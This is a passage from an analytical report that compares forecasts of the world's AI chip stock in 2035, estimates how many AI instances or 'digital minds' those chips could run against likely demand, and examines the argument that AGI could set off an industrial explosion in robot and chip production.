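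At that point, growing fourfold a year would require spending on chips and data centres to triple every year, assuming computing gets 30% cheaper each year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029 and $27 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concluded that this could happen only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster. It didn't predict that progress would stop if spending levelled off, because the stock would keep growing for years and companies could still train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. Projecting OpenAI's fourfold growth to 2035 mistakes a change in market share for growth in the world's capacity.

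### Shiller's five scenarios

Shiller (2026) projects the stock under five sets of assumptions about how fast chips improve and how much buyers spend on them. He estimates that the world produces the equivalent of roughly 5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips a year, or 10²² FLOP/s. He bases this on Nvidia's announced sales of more than 3.5 million Blackwells, which he guesses were about 60% of world output. He assumes that all chips last five years and that a third of those remaining fail each year after that, so with constant production the stock would level off at about seven times yearly output.

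He doesn't state the number format behind his totals, which affects the conversion to H100e. Dividing 10²² FLOP/s by 5 million chips gives 2 × 10¹⁵ per Blackwell, which matches the 32-bit figures in his table of chip speeds. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in that format, so the totals should be divided by 10¹⁵. (The 32-bit figures look like Nvidia's ratings for cases in which the chip can skip multiplications by zero, and the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed is also 10¹⁵.) Using the H100's 8-bit speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ instead would halve the figures in both H100e columns of the table below.

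| Scenario | Chip improvement | Yearly spending on chips | 2030 (H100e) | 2035 (FLOP/s) | 2035 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | None | No change | 78 million | 1.0 × 10²³ | 100 million |
| Rather conservative | 2× in 5 years, 2× more in the next 10 | 3× in 5 years | 270 million | 8.3 × 10²³ | 830 million |
| Moderate | 8× in 8 years, 2× more in the next 5 | 10× by 2032, to $1 trillion | 620 million | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 billion |
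| Rather optimistic | 64× in 15 years | 25× in 10 years, to $2.5 trillion | 710 million | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 19 billion |
| Highly optimistic | 16× in 6 years, 32× more in the next 10 | 50×, to $5 trillion | 1.1 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 27 billion |

The most conservative scenario is already out of date. Its chip stock reaches 100 million H100e only in 2035, but at current sales the world will pass that number in 2027 or 2028.

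The three highest totals are probably too high for the spending they assume. Shiller starts from about $100 billion of chip spending in 2025, but Nvidia alone took $111 billion in computing revenue between February and October of that year, according to Epoch AI. His chip count was close to Epoch AI's, so his starting price per H100e is too low, at $10,000 or less compared with about $14,000 in 2026, and every later dollar buys too many chips. The printed totals are also 15% to 40% higher than a year-by-year calculation from the stated assumptions.

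Applying the moderate scenario's assumptions about spending and improvement to the 2026 figures instead (35 million H100e for $500 billion) gives about 2.5 billion H100e in 2035. That is a third of the printed total and the same as the $2 trillion row of the spending table. The result should be close to that row because chips are about half the cost of a data centre.

Electricity would not stop the moderate scenario even at its printed size. It would need 250 GW if an H100e used 34 watts in 2035, or 750 GW at 100 watts. The highly optimistic scenario would need 0.9 to 2.8 TW, or between a quarter and four fifths of today's generation. Shiller doubts that power will be a major constraint until the stock is above 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP/s, even without better chips. He reasons that 1% of the world's electricity would cost under $100 billion a year, which is little compared with the price of the chips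 it would run. But 10²⁴ FLOP/s is a billion H100e, which at 0.7 kW each would use a fifth of the world's electricity. Power companies would need to build far more capacity than the IEA expects, and the price of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly they could build it.

Shiller calls his scenarios lower bounds because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up chip development. That label fits the conservative scenarios better than the optimistic ones, which already assume the world spends trillions of dollars a year on chips.

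### A forecast that can already be checked

AI 2027 contains one of the few detailed forecasts of the chip stock that are old enough to compare with events. Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast in April 2025, projected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million by December 2027. He multiplied an expected 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the total chip area that factories make.

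On that path, the stock would have reached about 25 million chips by the end of May 2026. Dean counted chips produced, so the fair comparison is with chips sold. Makers had sold about 31 million by then, roughly a quarter more than forecast, if Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is right and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips running was slightly below the forecast, at 19 million to 24 million.

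Dean's forecast overestimated the starting stock of chips and underestimated its growth, and the two errors partly cancelled. He put the stock at 4 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 8.5 million a year later, while Epoch AI's tables give 1.6 million and 6.9 million. Part of the difference is that his count covers more makers and some older chips. He projected that factories would make 11 million H100e in 2025 and 25 million in 2026, but the actual numbers are about 14 million and 35 million. Spending on AI data centres has also exceeded his forecast, which was $600 billion for 2026.

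The forecast of 100 million by December 2027 now looks cautious. With 55 million sold by the end of 2026, makers would need to sell 45 million in 2027 to reach it. Buyers could get that many without spending more than in 2026, because each dollar will buy about 30% more. If sales grew 2.5-fold again, the total would be around 140 million, with about 90 million to 110 million running.

A correct forecast of the chip stock is weak evidence for the rest of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean described his estimates of chip production as mostly independent of the scenario. He based them on the expansion plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, and of the main memory suppliers.

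His figures stop at 2027, but he expected growth in chip production to slow after that, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, as AI chips take up more of the most advanced factories' capacity. If the chips also improve 1.35-fold a year, yearly additions would grow 1.7-fold a year. Starting from his estimate of 60 million H100e added in 2027, the stock would reach about 9.6 billion by the end of 2035. At his costs, which fall to $15,000 per H100e in 2027, buyers would be spending about $5 trillion a year by then. This estimate, based on factory output, is a little above the top of the range that spending allows.

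### Industry forecasts

Forecasts from the chip industry imply fewer chips. Deloitte thinks annual sales of all semiconductors will likely grow from $975 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion by 2036, or about 7% a year. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, which makes AI chips, expects the market for data-centre AI chips to reach $1 trillion by 2030. Both forecasts could be right if AI chips keep their present share of about half of all semiconductor sales and AI chip sales stop growing after 2030. In that case, chipmakers would sell about 2.9 billion H100e by the end of 2035.

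The market research firm IDC expects investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is 33% growth a year, half the rate at which the largest cloud companies have been raising their spending. Epoch AI estimates that spending is already close to $1 trillion, so IDC presumably counts less than Epoch AI does.

Industry forecasters have mostly had to revise their numbers upwards. Deloitte raised its estimate of 2026 AI chip sales from $300 billion to $500 billion after a trade body increased its forecast for the whole chip market. AMD's Lisa Su had earlier forecast a market of more than $500 billion by 2028. AMD benefits if investors believe the market will be large, but its forecasts have not been too high so far.

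Deloitte also describes how spending could fall. Buyers have already ordered the chips for 2026, but they could cancel or delay data centres in 2027 and 2028 if AI earns less than they hoped. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips they need. In the lowest row of the spending table, spending halves in 2027 and never recovers, but the stock still reaches 0.8 billion H100e by 2035. Total sales would have to fall much further to keep the stock below half a billion.

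### Training runs and announced factories

Some projections to 2035 are for the computation used to train a single model, not for the total stock of chips. Sharma starts with a frontier training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and projects growth at three rates. If training computation grows 3.5 times a year, the trend since 2012, a run in 2035 would take about 2.5 × 10³¹ operations. At 4.2 times a year it would take about 10³², and at 10 times a year about 3 × 10³⁵.

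The slowest of these rates would already require too many chips. If developers trained for 100 days and their chips achieved 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a run of 2.5 × 10³¹ operations would occupy

2.5 × 10³¹ ÷ (8.6 × 10⁶ seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 7 billion H100e.

That is every chip in the highest row of the spending table working on one model. Training computation has grown faster than the chip stock because successive runs have used a larger share of the chips and often lasted longer. Neither trend can continue for nine more years.

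Sharma tests his scenarios against energy instead of chip numbers and finds the first two feasible if chips become at least 100 times more efficient by 2035. But efficiency gains of 40% a year for nine years would give a factor of only 21. He also allows the energy for a training run to grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold, and says this is consistent with the IEA's projection that data centres will roughly double their electricity use between 2024 and 2030. A single run's energy use could grow that much only by taking a far larger share of the total. He rejects the fastest scenario as a forecast because it would need efficiency close to the thermodynamic limit.

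Some announced plans would also far exceed anything in the spending table. In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI to make chips for more than a terawatt of AI computing capacity each year. A terawatt is nearly a third of the world's average electricity generation. If data centres cost as much per gigawatt as the one in New Carlisle, which cost $35 billion for 1.1 GW, those needed to hold one year's chips would cost about $32 trillion, more than a quarter of world GDP. The companies project that they will invest $119 billion in the chip factory, and according to Sharma they had not yet broken ground.

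## How many instances that stock could run, and how many would be wanted

If spending on AI data centres rises to $2 trillion a year by 2035, the world will have about 2.5 billion H100e. Assume that owners use half of the chips for inference and that those chips reach a fifth of their 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The computing power available for running AI is then

2.5 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

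That stock could run 250 million instances if each needed as much compute as Carlsmith estimates for the human brain, or 180 billion copies of the small model Llama-2 7B, each generating 100 tokens a second.

Published estimates for the mid-2030s vary even more, from tens of thousands to several trillion instances. Some forecasters estimate how many instances the chips could run, while others estimate how many people and companies would want.

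### Minds and agents

Shiller does both, but he counts only what he calls digital minds. He defines them by five observable traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in a physical or digital environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system can qualify without all five, and he takes no position on whether digital minds have conscious experiences. He scores each trait from 1 to 3, then squares the total because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. When the results are scaled so that the maximum is 1, a virtual friend scores 0.87 and a virtual researcher 0.36.

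Much of the AI now running would count only weakly as a digital mind, or not at all, because a program that gives intelligent answers but has no lasting goals or personality doesn't really qualify. People can already generate text, images and code without anything more mind-like, so the number of digital minds can be far smaller than the number of instances.

A looser definition gives a far larger number. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the strain that AI will put on networks, forecasts 2 to 5 trillion AI agents by 2036, or 50 to 100 for every device connected to the internet. The count includes chatbots, inference engines and small background services. If all of them ran at once on the 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP/s above, each could run Llama-2 7B at only 4 to 9 tokens a second. The forecast is possible only if most agents are very simple or idle most of the time.

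### Dividing up the chips

Shiller's estimate of supply multiplies the world's computing power by the share that goes to digital minds and divides by what one mind needs. His moderate scenario has 7.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in 2035. If 0.01% of that goes to digital minds the size of Llama-2 7B, it can run

7.45 × 10²⁴ × 0.0001 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 530 million

of them at once. His "rather optimistic" scenario has 1.93 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and a share of 0.1% gives 14 billion. The larger stock accounts for a factor of only 2.6 between the two results, and the larger share for a factor of ten.

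He considers shares from 0.001% to 10% and thinks 0.001% to 0.1% is most likely. The low end would fit a world in which a few digital minds supervise specialised tools that do most of the computing. The high end might apply if copying the way humans think is one of the best ways to build AGI. He admits that these limits "aren't particularly principled". The table shows how much the limits matter in the moderate scenario.

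| Share of computing power | Minds the size of Llama-2 7B | Minds the size of a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 53 million | 75,000 |
| 0.01% | 530 million | 750,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.3 billion | 7.5 million |
| 10% | 530 billion | 750 million |
| 100% | 5.3 trillion | 7.5 billion |

The last row shows the maximum number of instances the chips could run if they did nothing else and never waited for data. That is almost one brain, or more than 600 small models, for every person alive.

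Shiller makes no separate allowance for training or for utilisation, so his share has to cover both. If half of the chips do inference at a fifth of their peak speed, all the running AI in the world uses 10% of peak computing power. His upper limit of 10% would then mean that every running AI is a digital mind, and his 0.01% would mean that about one in every thousand AI operations runs one. The 0.01% is then a guess about how much of the AI people use will have a personality and goals of its own, which can't be estimated from chip forecasts.

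With the corrected stock of 2.5 billion H100e in place of his 7.5 billion, every number in the table falls by two thirds.

### Adding up the uses

To estimate demand, Shiller considers sixteen kinds of product, including virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, personal assistants, office workers, researchers, military drones and characters in games. For each, he estimates when a good version will go on sale, how many people might want one, how quickly they will adopt it and what fraction of the products will count as minds. A program then repeatedly draws random values for these quantities and records the results.

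He thinks robot pets, for example, are equally likely to arrive around 2028 to 2032 or never to succeed. If they succeed, between 0.25% and 2% of the target customers buy one in the first year, and sales then grow by about 70% a year until 10% to 30% of the customers own one. One buyer in five gets two. With a hypothetical 100 million target customers, 1% of whom bought at first, there would be 1.2 million robot pets in the first year and about 17 million five years later. If 20% of the customers eventually owned one, the total would level off at around 24 million.

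Added up across all the products, the results for 2035 are:

- 250 million digital minds at the median
- 2.5 billion at the mean
- 20 billion at the upper end.

The mean is ten times the median because several products will probably never exist as digital minds but would be very popular if they did. For example, a product with a 40% chance of reaching a billion copies and a 60% chance of none has a median of zero and a mean of 400 million. Shiller's virtual researchers and office workers are examples of such products. Companies will almost certainly use AI for this work, but he doubts that the systems will have personalities or lasting goals, since specialised tools might do it better.

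The median and the upper figure are less meaningful than they look, because he gets both by adding up results for separate products. He adds up the sixteen medians, but a sum of medians can be far below the median of the total. Ten independent products like the one in the example would have medians that add up to zero, yet the chance that none of them succeeds is less than 1%. So 250 million is probably too low for a central estimate on his own assumptions. The upper figure adds up the 97.5th percentile of every product, so reaching it would require an extreme result for all sixteen at once. Adding up means is valid, but the mean depends mostly on a few unlikely outcomes.

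He also treats the products as separate, although one AI system might serve someone as friend, therapist and secretary. Counting it three times would make the total too high.

These figures count roles, and most roles need little computing time. If all 250 million minds were active six hours a week, like a virtual friend, about 9 million would be running at once on average. Robot pets would be active three hours a day, and virtual pets 5 to 100 hours a year. In the mean estimate, office workers and researchers make up much more of the total and would run around the clock, so as many as 2.5 billion instances might run at once.

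### Whether there would be enough chips

Shiller thinks computing power will probably not limit the number of digital minds. The industry has met the demand for processors for half a century. Most of the uses in his median estimate are limited by the number of people and the hours in their day, since a person can only talk to so many virtual friends. Systems could also use small models for most tasks and larger ones for difficult moments. If demand did exceed supply, higher prices would encourage companies to make more chips and use them more fully.

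As a check on his conclusion, the next table shows how many H100e the world would need for his median and mean if chips reach a fifth of their peak speed.

| Size of each instance | 9 million running (median) | 2.5 billion running (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 100 tokens a second | 63,000 | 18 million |
| GPT-5, 100 tokens a second | 1.1 million | 300 million |
| Human brain (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 45 million | 12.5 billion |

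Five of the six figures are well within a stock of 2.5 billion chips, and the two smallest are within today's stock. Only billions of instances that each need as much computing power as a brain and work nonstop would require more chips than the world is likely to have. Shiller's conclusion holds for AI friends, tutors and game characters even if each needs that much computing power, but it is much less certain for AI that does people's jobs.

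Research and office work could use almost unlimited computing power. Shiller expects that mathematics and biochemistry might absorb practically any amount. He also suggests that an AI service might one day use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-5 to produce a picture or a piece of advice, and that people might ask for a second opinion on every choice they make.

Cost is unlikely to hold companies back if AI can do the work. If chips run at a fifth of their peak speed, a brain-sized instance takes five H100e. In 2035 each H100e might cost $2,700, including its share of the data centre. Spread over five years, that is $540 a year each, or $2,700 a year for all five. Electricity at Shiller's price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $300 to $900 a year, depending on how efficient the chips are. The instance would cost $3,000 to $3,600 a year and could work three shifts a day. A software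 engineer who earns $50 to $100 an hour makes that much in less than two weeks.

At that price companies would want far more AI workers than the chips could run, and would bid up the price of computing time. The 250 million brain-sized instances, working three shifts a day, would do the work of 750 million people, fewer than the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. Computing power would then be the limit. If each instance needed only as much computing power as GPT-5, the same chips could run around 10 billion instances, and companies might run out of useful work for them, or people to supervise them, before they ran out of computing power.

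That depends on AI being able to do whole jobs. If it can do only parts of them, demand will level off once it has taken over those parts.

Shiller points out that the case for counting AI systems as digital minds is weakest in the uses that could absorb the most computing power. Companies may not benefit from giving a research system a personality, and may prefer that their AI workers not look like slaves. Demand for computing power could therefore be unlimited while the number of digital minds stays modest.

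### How much of the stock would run AI

Nobody measures what share of the world's AI chips do inference. At the end of 2025 the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the working chips. If they used 45% and devoted half of those to inference, close to the 44% that OpenAI devoted, a little over a fifth of the world's working chips were running their models. The chips that the five didn't use were used by cloud companies' other customers, smaller developers and services such as video recommendations. Some of those chips also run language models, but there is no published estimate of how many.

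Spending figures suggest that inference is taking a larger share. Futurum (2026), a market research firm, estimates that inference made up 26% of spending on infrastructure for AI platforms in 2022, matched training in 2024 and will reach 72% by 2030. But the market it measures is only about $39 billion a year in its most recent figures, compared with nearly $1 trillion of capital spending on AI. The estimates may also be a poor guide to the chips that large developers use themselves.

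There is an economic reason to expect a fairly even split between training and inference. Developers can often use more computation in training so that a model needs less to run at the same quality, or use less in training and let the model think for longer. Suppose that ten times as much training computation cuts inference computation to a tenth, so that the product of the two stays constant. If the product is 100, a developer could use 50 units for training and 2 for inference, a total of 52, or 10 units for each, a total of 20. The total is always lowest when the two are equal. Real trade-offs are less neat and hold only over a limited range, but a developer that put nearly all its computation into one side would usually be wasting money.

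A company that replaced its human researchers with AI couldn't use all its chips to run the AI researchers, because they would need some for experiments. Final training runs accounted for a minority of the research computing budget at all three companies that Epoch AI could compare, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest presumably went to experiments.

On the other hand, a company with AI that could do any remote job would have a strong reason to move chips into inference and rent everyone else's. It could outbid nearly any other customer because it could earn more from each hour of computing time. If several companies had such AI, they would bid against each other, and the chips would still end up running AI workers. A government could prevent this by keeping the model on its own secure computers. Otherwise, the share of chips used for inference might rise from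 perhaps a third today to three quarters or more within a few years of AGI.

Even the chips that owners reserve for inference are idle part of the time. Shiller thinks most of the world's computing power may go unused at any given moment. He imagines warehoused drones with powerful chips, and phones whose owners use the AI processor once every five or ten minutes.

Utilisation in data centres is improving, but it cannot exceed 100%. If it rose from 20% by nearly 80% a year, as Epoch AI's index of agentic inference implies, it would be 35% after one year and 63% after two, and would reach that limit in the third. Better memory might therefore triple the number of instances by 2035, but not raise it a hundredfold.

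### Copies of one frontier model

Other estimates extend Davidson's training-cluster method to later years. Epoch AI has published code that projects the largest possible training run from limits on power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips. Epoch's analysis stopped at 2030, but extending the projection to 2035 gives a run of about 1.8 × 10³⁰ operations, some 86,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. In this projection, training runs grow about fourfold a year until 2029, after which limited electricity slows growth to around 1.6-fold a year.

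A 100-day run needs 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP/s, or about 520 million H100e at 40% utilisation. That is a fifth of a stock of 2.5 billion, a share one developer could plausibly have. The run is a fourteenth the size of the one in Sharma's slowest scenario.

The number of copies the cluster could run afterwards depends on how the compute needed to run each copy has changed. The next table counts 13 tokens a second, or 10 words a second, as one human equivalent in every estimate except the one based on the brain.

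| Assumption about each copy | Copies on the training cluster in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Its cost rises in proportion to training computation | 52,000–520,000 |
| Its cost rises with the square root of training computation | 34 million–110 million |
| It needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, like the brain | 210 million |
| Its cost stays at GPT-4's level | 58 billion |
| Its cost stays at GPT-4's level, but it needs ten times as many tokens as a person | 5.8 billion |

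The top row assumes that the computation needed to run each copy grows as fast as the cluster, so the number of copies is the same in every year. This assumption is the hardest to defend, since a token in 2035 would take 86,000 times as much computation as one from GPT-4. OpenAI's later models have needed about as much computation per token as GPT-4o. The range reflects uncertainty about how many of GPT-4's parameters are active for each token.

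The second row assumes Chinchilla scaling, as Davidson did, so a model trained with 86,000 times as much computation would have about 290 times as many parameters. Analysts have estimated that an H100 can generate about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, which implies a little under one token a second with the larger model. The higher figure in that row assumes that better memory raises utilisation from 15% to 50%.

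The calculation that assumes constant costs starts from ChatGPT's traffic in 2024, when around 26 million people a day each sent 15 messages and got 2,000 tokens back per message. That comes to 9 million tokens a second, or 675,000 human equivalents. Multiplying by the growth in training runs gives 58 billion human equivalents in 2035. The same method gives 7.8 million for 2025, while Epoch AI's later estimate of OpenAI's output, 19 trillion tokens a day, implies 16 million. So far, the assumption of constant costs has been too cautious, at least as a forecast of how many tokens a company produces.

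The last row allows for AI that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. If it needed 3 to 33 times as many, the range from METR's software tasks, the 58 billion copies would be equivalent to 1.8 billion to 19 billion workers. If the first AGI needed 10,000 times as many, they would be equivalent to only 5.8 million.

Assuming a slower human token rate raises every count based on tokens. People type at little more than one token a second, and using that as the human rate would give eleven times as many workers from the same chips.

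### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about how fast the number of AI systems with subjective experience might grow. The participants included AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The survey's definition is stricter than Shiller's because it requires a system to be capable of subjective experience and to have roughly a human's capacity to benefit or suffer. Participants were told to assume that the first such system would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

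The median answers were that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of

- 1,000 people after one year
- 1 million after two years
- 1 billion after five years
- 1 trillion after ten years.

The averages were much longer, at 89 years for a billion people and almost 500 for a trillion, even excluding participants who answered "never". A few participants gave answers in the hundreds or thousands of years.

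The median times are shorter because they assume a first digital mind by 2040. Participants gave that only a 40% chance, and one remarked that digital minds must be easy to make in a world where one arrives that early. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

Participants gave computing power as one of their main reasons for expecting fast growth. By the time a developer can make one digital mind, it will already have the chips to run many. If each human-sized mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a million would fit on today's chips, since 30 million H100e could run about 3 million under the same assumptions about inference and utilisation. A billion would need four times the 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP/s available in 2035, so the median answer requires more chips, better utilisation or minds that need less computation than the brain,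 none of which is far-fetched.

A trillion instances would be much harder to run, requiring 10²⁷ FLOP/s, or 4,000 times the capacity available in 2035. Some of the reasoning in the survey treats this as achievable because the computing power for training AI has grown 4.6-fold a year and software has become three times as efficient each year. But the 4.6-fold rate describes individual training runs, and the world's chip stock can't keep growing that quickly. Threefold annual software improvements could close the gap by themselves in seven or eight years, but only if they reduced the computing power needed to run instances as well as to train models.

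The participants also disagree with Shiller about what digital minds will be for. The median participant expected only 10% to be designed for social contact with people, although about a third of participants expected a majority to be designed for this. In Shiller's median estimate, social uses dominate. If the participants are right, a count based on the number of people who want a virtual friend leaves out most digital minds.

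### The estimates on a common basis

To make the estimates comparable, the table's last column gives the number of instances that 2.5 billion H100e could run at once in 2035 if half the chips run inference at a fifth of their peak speed. For Shiller's demand figures, it gives the number users would run at once.

| Estimate | Original figure | FLOP/s per instance | Running at once, common basis |
|---|---|---|---|
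| Shiller, supply | 530 million–14 billion | 1.4 × 10¹² | 180 billion |
| One cluster, GPT-4's running cost | 58 billion | 4.7 × 10¹² | 53 billion |
| GPT-5 at 100 tokens a second | – | 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹³ | 4–25 billion |
| One cluster, brain-sized copies | 210 million | 10¹⁵ | 250 million |
| Caviola and Saad, five years after the first digital mind | 1 billion human equivalents | 10¹⁵ | 250 million |
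| One cluster, cost rises with the square root of training | 34–110 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 180 million |
| One cluster, cost rises in proportion to training | 52,000–520,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 million |
| Shiller, demand, median | 250 million roles | – | 9 million wanted |
| Shiller, demand, mean | 2.5 billion roles | – | up to 2.5 billion wanted |

Shiller's supply estimate rises the most because the common basis drops his assumption that only a tiny share of the chips runs digital minds. Little else about the chips varies between rows, so the remaining differences come almost entirely from the computing power each instance needs.

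Without an industrial explosion, the inputs matter in this order:

| Input | Plausible range for 2035 | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per instance | 1.4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 700× |
| Chip stock | 0.8 to 7 billion H100e | 9× |
| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6× |
| Share used for inference | 25% to 75% | 3× |

If the four inputs are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, computing power per instance accounts for about four fifths of the uncertainty, measured as the variance of the count's logarithm. Converting instances into workers adds a further factor of about 11 for the tokens AI needs per task. Counting only digital minds adds a factor of 10,000, from the range of shares Shiller considers. That factor is larger than all the uncertainty about the chips combined.

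With brain-sized instances, the other three ranges together give between 10 million and 1.6 billion running at once in 2035. With instances the size of Llama-2 7B, they give between 7 billion and 1.1 trillion, so even the highest estimate for brain-sized instances is below the lowest estimate for the smaller ones.

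## The argument that AGI would set off an industrial explosion

The estimates for 2035 so far assume that people design the chips and build and run the factories. If AI could do that work, production might grow much faster than current spending suggests. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. Forethought, the Oxford research institute that published it, studies the effects of advanced AI. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), makes a similar case from US government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

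The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do the cognitive work that people do.
2. Robots under AI control take over physical work.
3. Factories and robots make more factories and robots without human workers, so production grows exponentially.
4. Manufacturers learn from experience, so robots get cheaper and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Growth could stall at any of these steps. For example, if AI could think but not control robots, it would produce a lot of software and research, but people would still have to build the fabs.

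### Cheap thinking and the chip loop

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes what might happen before capable robots arrive, starting with 10 million digital workers doing AI research. That figure is based mainly on Denain, Ho and Sevilla's estimate that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers in 2025, and on other companies having similar amounts of computing power.

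The workers first improve AI software. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that automated research would most likely fit three years of progress into one. Software efficiency has been improving about threefold a year, so three years of progress would let the same chips run 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many workers, or 270 million. The next year, the chip stock doubles, which raises the number of workers to 540 million.

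Chips contribute only the last doubling, which continues the existing trend. The feedback loop would begin once AI workers earned money. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do work worth $20 or even $200 in that time, so companies would invest trillions of dollars in chips and assign AI workers to speed up chip production. More chips would also allow more training, which would make each AI worker more valuable. 80,000 Hours sees early signs of this at the leading AI companies, whose computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and whose revenue has grown four- to fivefold.

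Some figures in this example are too low and others too high. The world's chip stock is growing about 2.75-fold in 2026, and a year of growth at that rate would turn 270 million workers into about 740 million. But the starting figure of 10 million covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, and would be lower if AI that could replace the best researchers needed more computation. The threefold yearly gain comes from studies of training, and 80,000 Hours assumes that the computation needed to run models falls at a similar rate.

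Critics can reasonably object that AI can't yet replace cognitive workers and may not be able to soon. Binder accepts that current systems are not close to AGI, and says his attempts to automate his own job failed. 80,000 Hours considers it quite likely that progress will slow after 2028, as computing power becomes harder to scale up, and that developers will clear the last obstacles at some point in the 2030s. Binder replies that he is asking what would happen to the economy if AI could do people's cognitive work, and that he doesn't need to know when it will.

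Even then, the loop would reach a limit once every office had all the expert advice it could use, because another chip would earn less than it cost. 80,000 Hours expects robotics to become the world's most profitable activity at that point.

### Tenfold output with human hands

AI could raise physical production before it had any robots, by telling people what to do. Davidson and Hadshar call this stage AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch them, correct their technique and reorganise whole factories around what it learned. They estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

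2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10.

The factor of 2 for better workers comes from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The factor of 3 is used because top firms are about three times as productive as the mean. The last factor assumes that people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work.

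All three look generous. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, part of Binder's series of posts explaining his calculations, cites US data showing that a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. Only about a third of the differences between factories come from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. On those figures, AI would raise the average factory's output by less than 20%. Firms can also have high output per worker because they own more machinery, which AI advice can't provide. And most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so the manual workforce could double only in rich countries.

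A twofold or threefold gain is easier to defend than a tenfold one. Whatever its size, the gain would come only once, because people can't keep getting more efficient.

### Whether robots could take over physical work

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work includes engineering and animation, which already require spatial reasoning and a grasp of how objects move. For decades, machines have been strong and precise enough to do skilled work under skilled control, but robots have lacked an operator cheaper than a person. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them.

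The robots would not be expensive, on his figures. A humanoid robot contains the same sorts of parts as a car, and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if factories made it in similar numbers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would produce about $260,000 of work a year, and so pay for itself in about six weeks.

There is less evidence for this step than for cheap cognitive labour. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who study growth under AGI, say that robotics is progressing more slowly than AI is on cognitive tasks. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work, because physical work covers a wider range of tasks and recording how people do them is expensive.

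Robots also take time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated how many the world makes and how fast production is growing:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
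| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but few categories are close to it. Humanoid production is growing much faster because factories made so few to begin with. Buyers mostly want humanoids for research or marketing, and most of today's models can't do much useful work.

If humanoids became useful enough for demand to surge, makers would soon run short of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so existing suppliers could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if they sold to nobody else. If each robot replaced four workers by working around the clock, as Binder assumes, a year's production would replace 2 million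 of the billions of people who do physical work.

80,000 Hours is far more optimistic. It suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make 100 million to a billion robots a year if they switched over. Making even 100 million would take 600 million planetary reducers a year, 200 times the present supply, so converting car factories wouldn't be enough.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips, since the tolerances are in micrometres and the factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold within about three years of a surge in demand. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American carmakers have refitted plants in 6 to 10 months. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, makers could be producing 1.5 million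 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five million to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Wars have produced similar accelerations. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year until the Second World War disrupted normal business, then 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with government money and wartime urgency.

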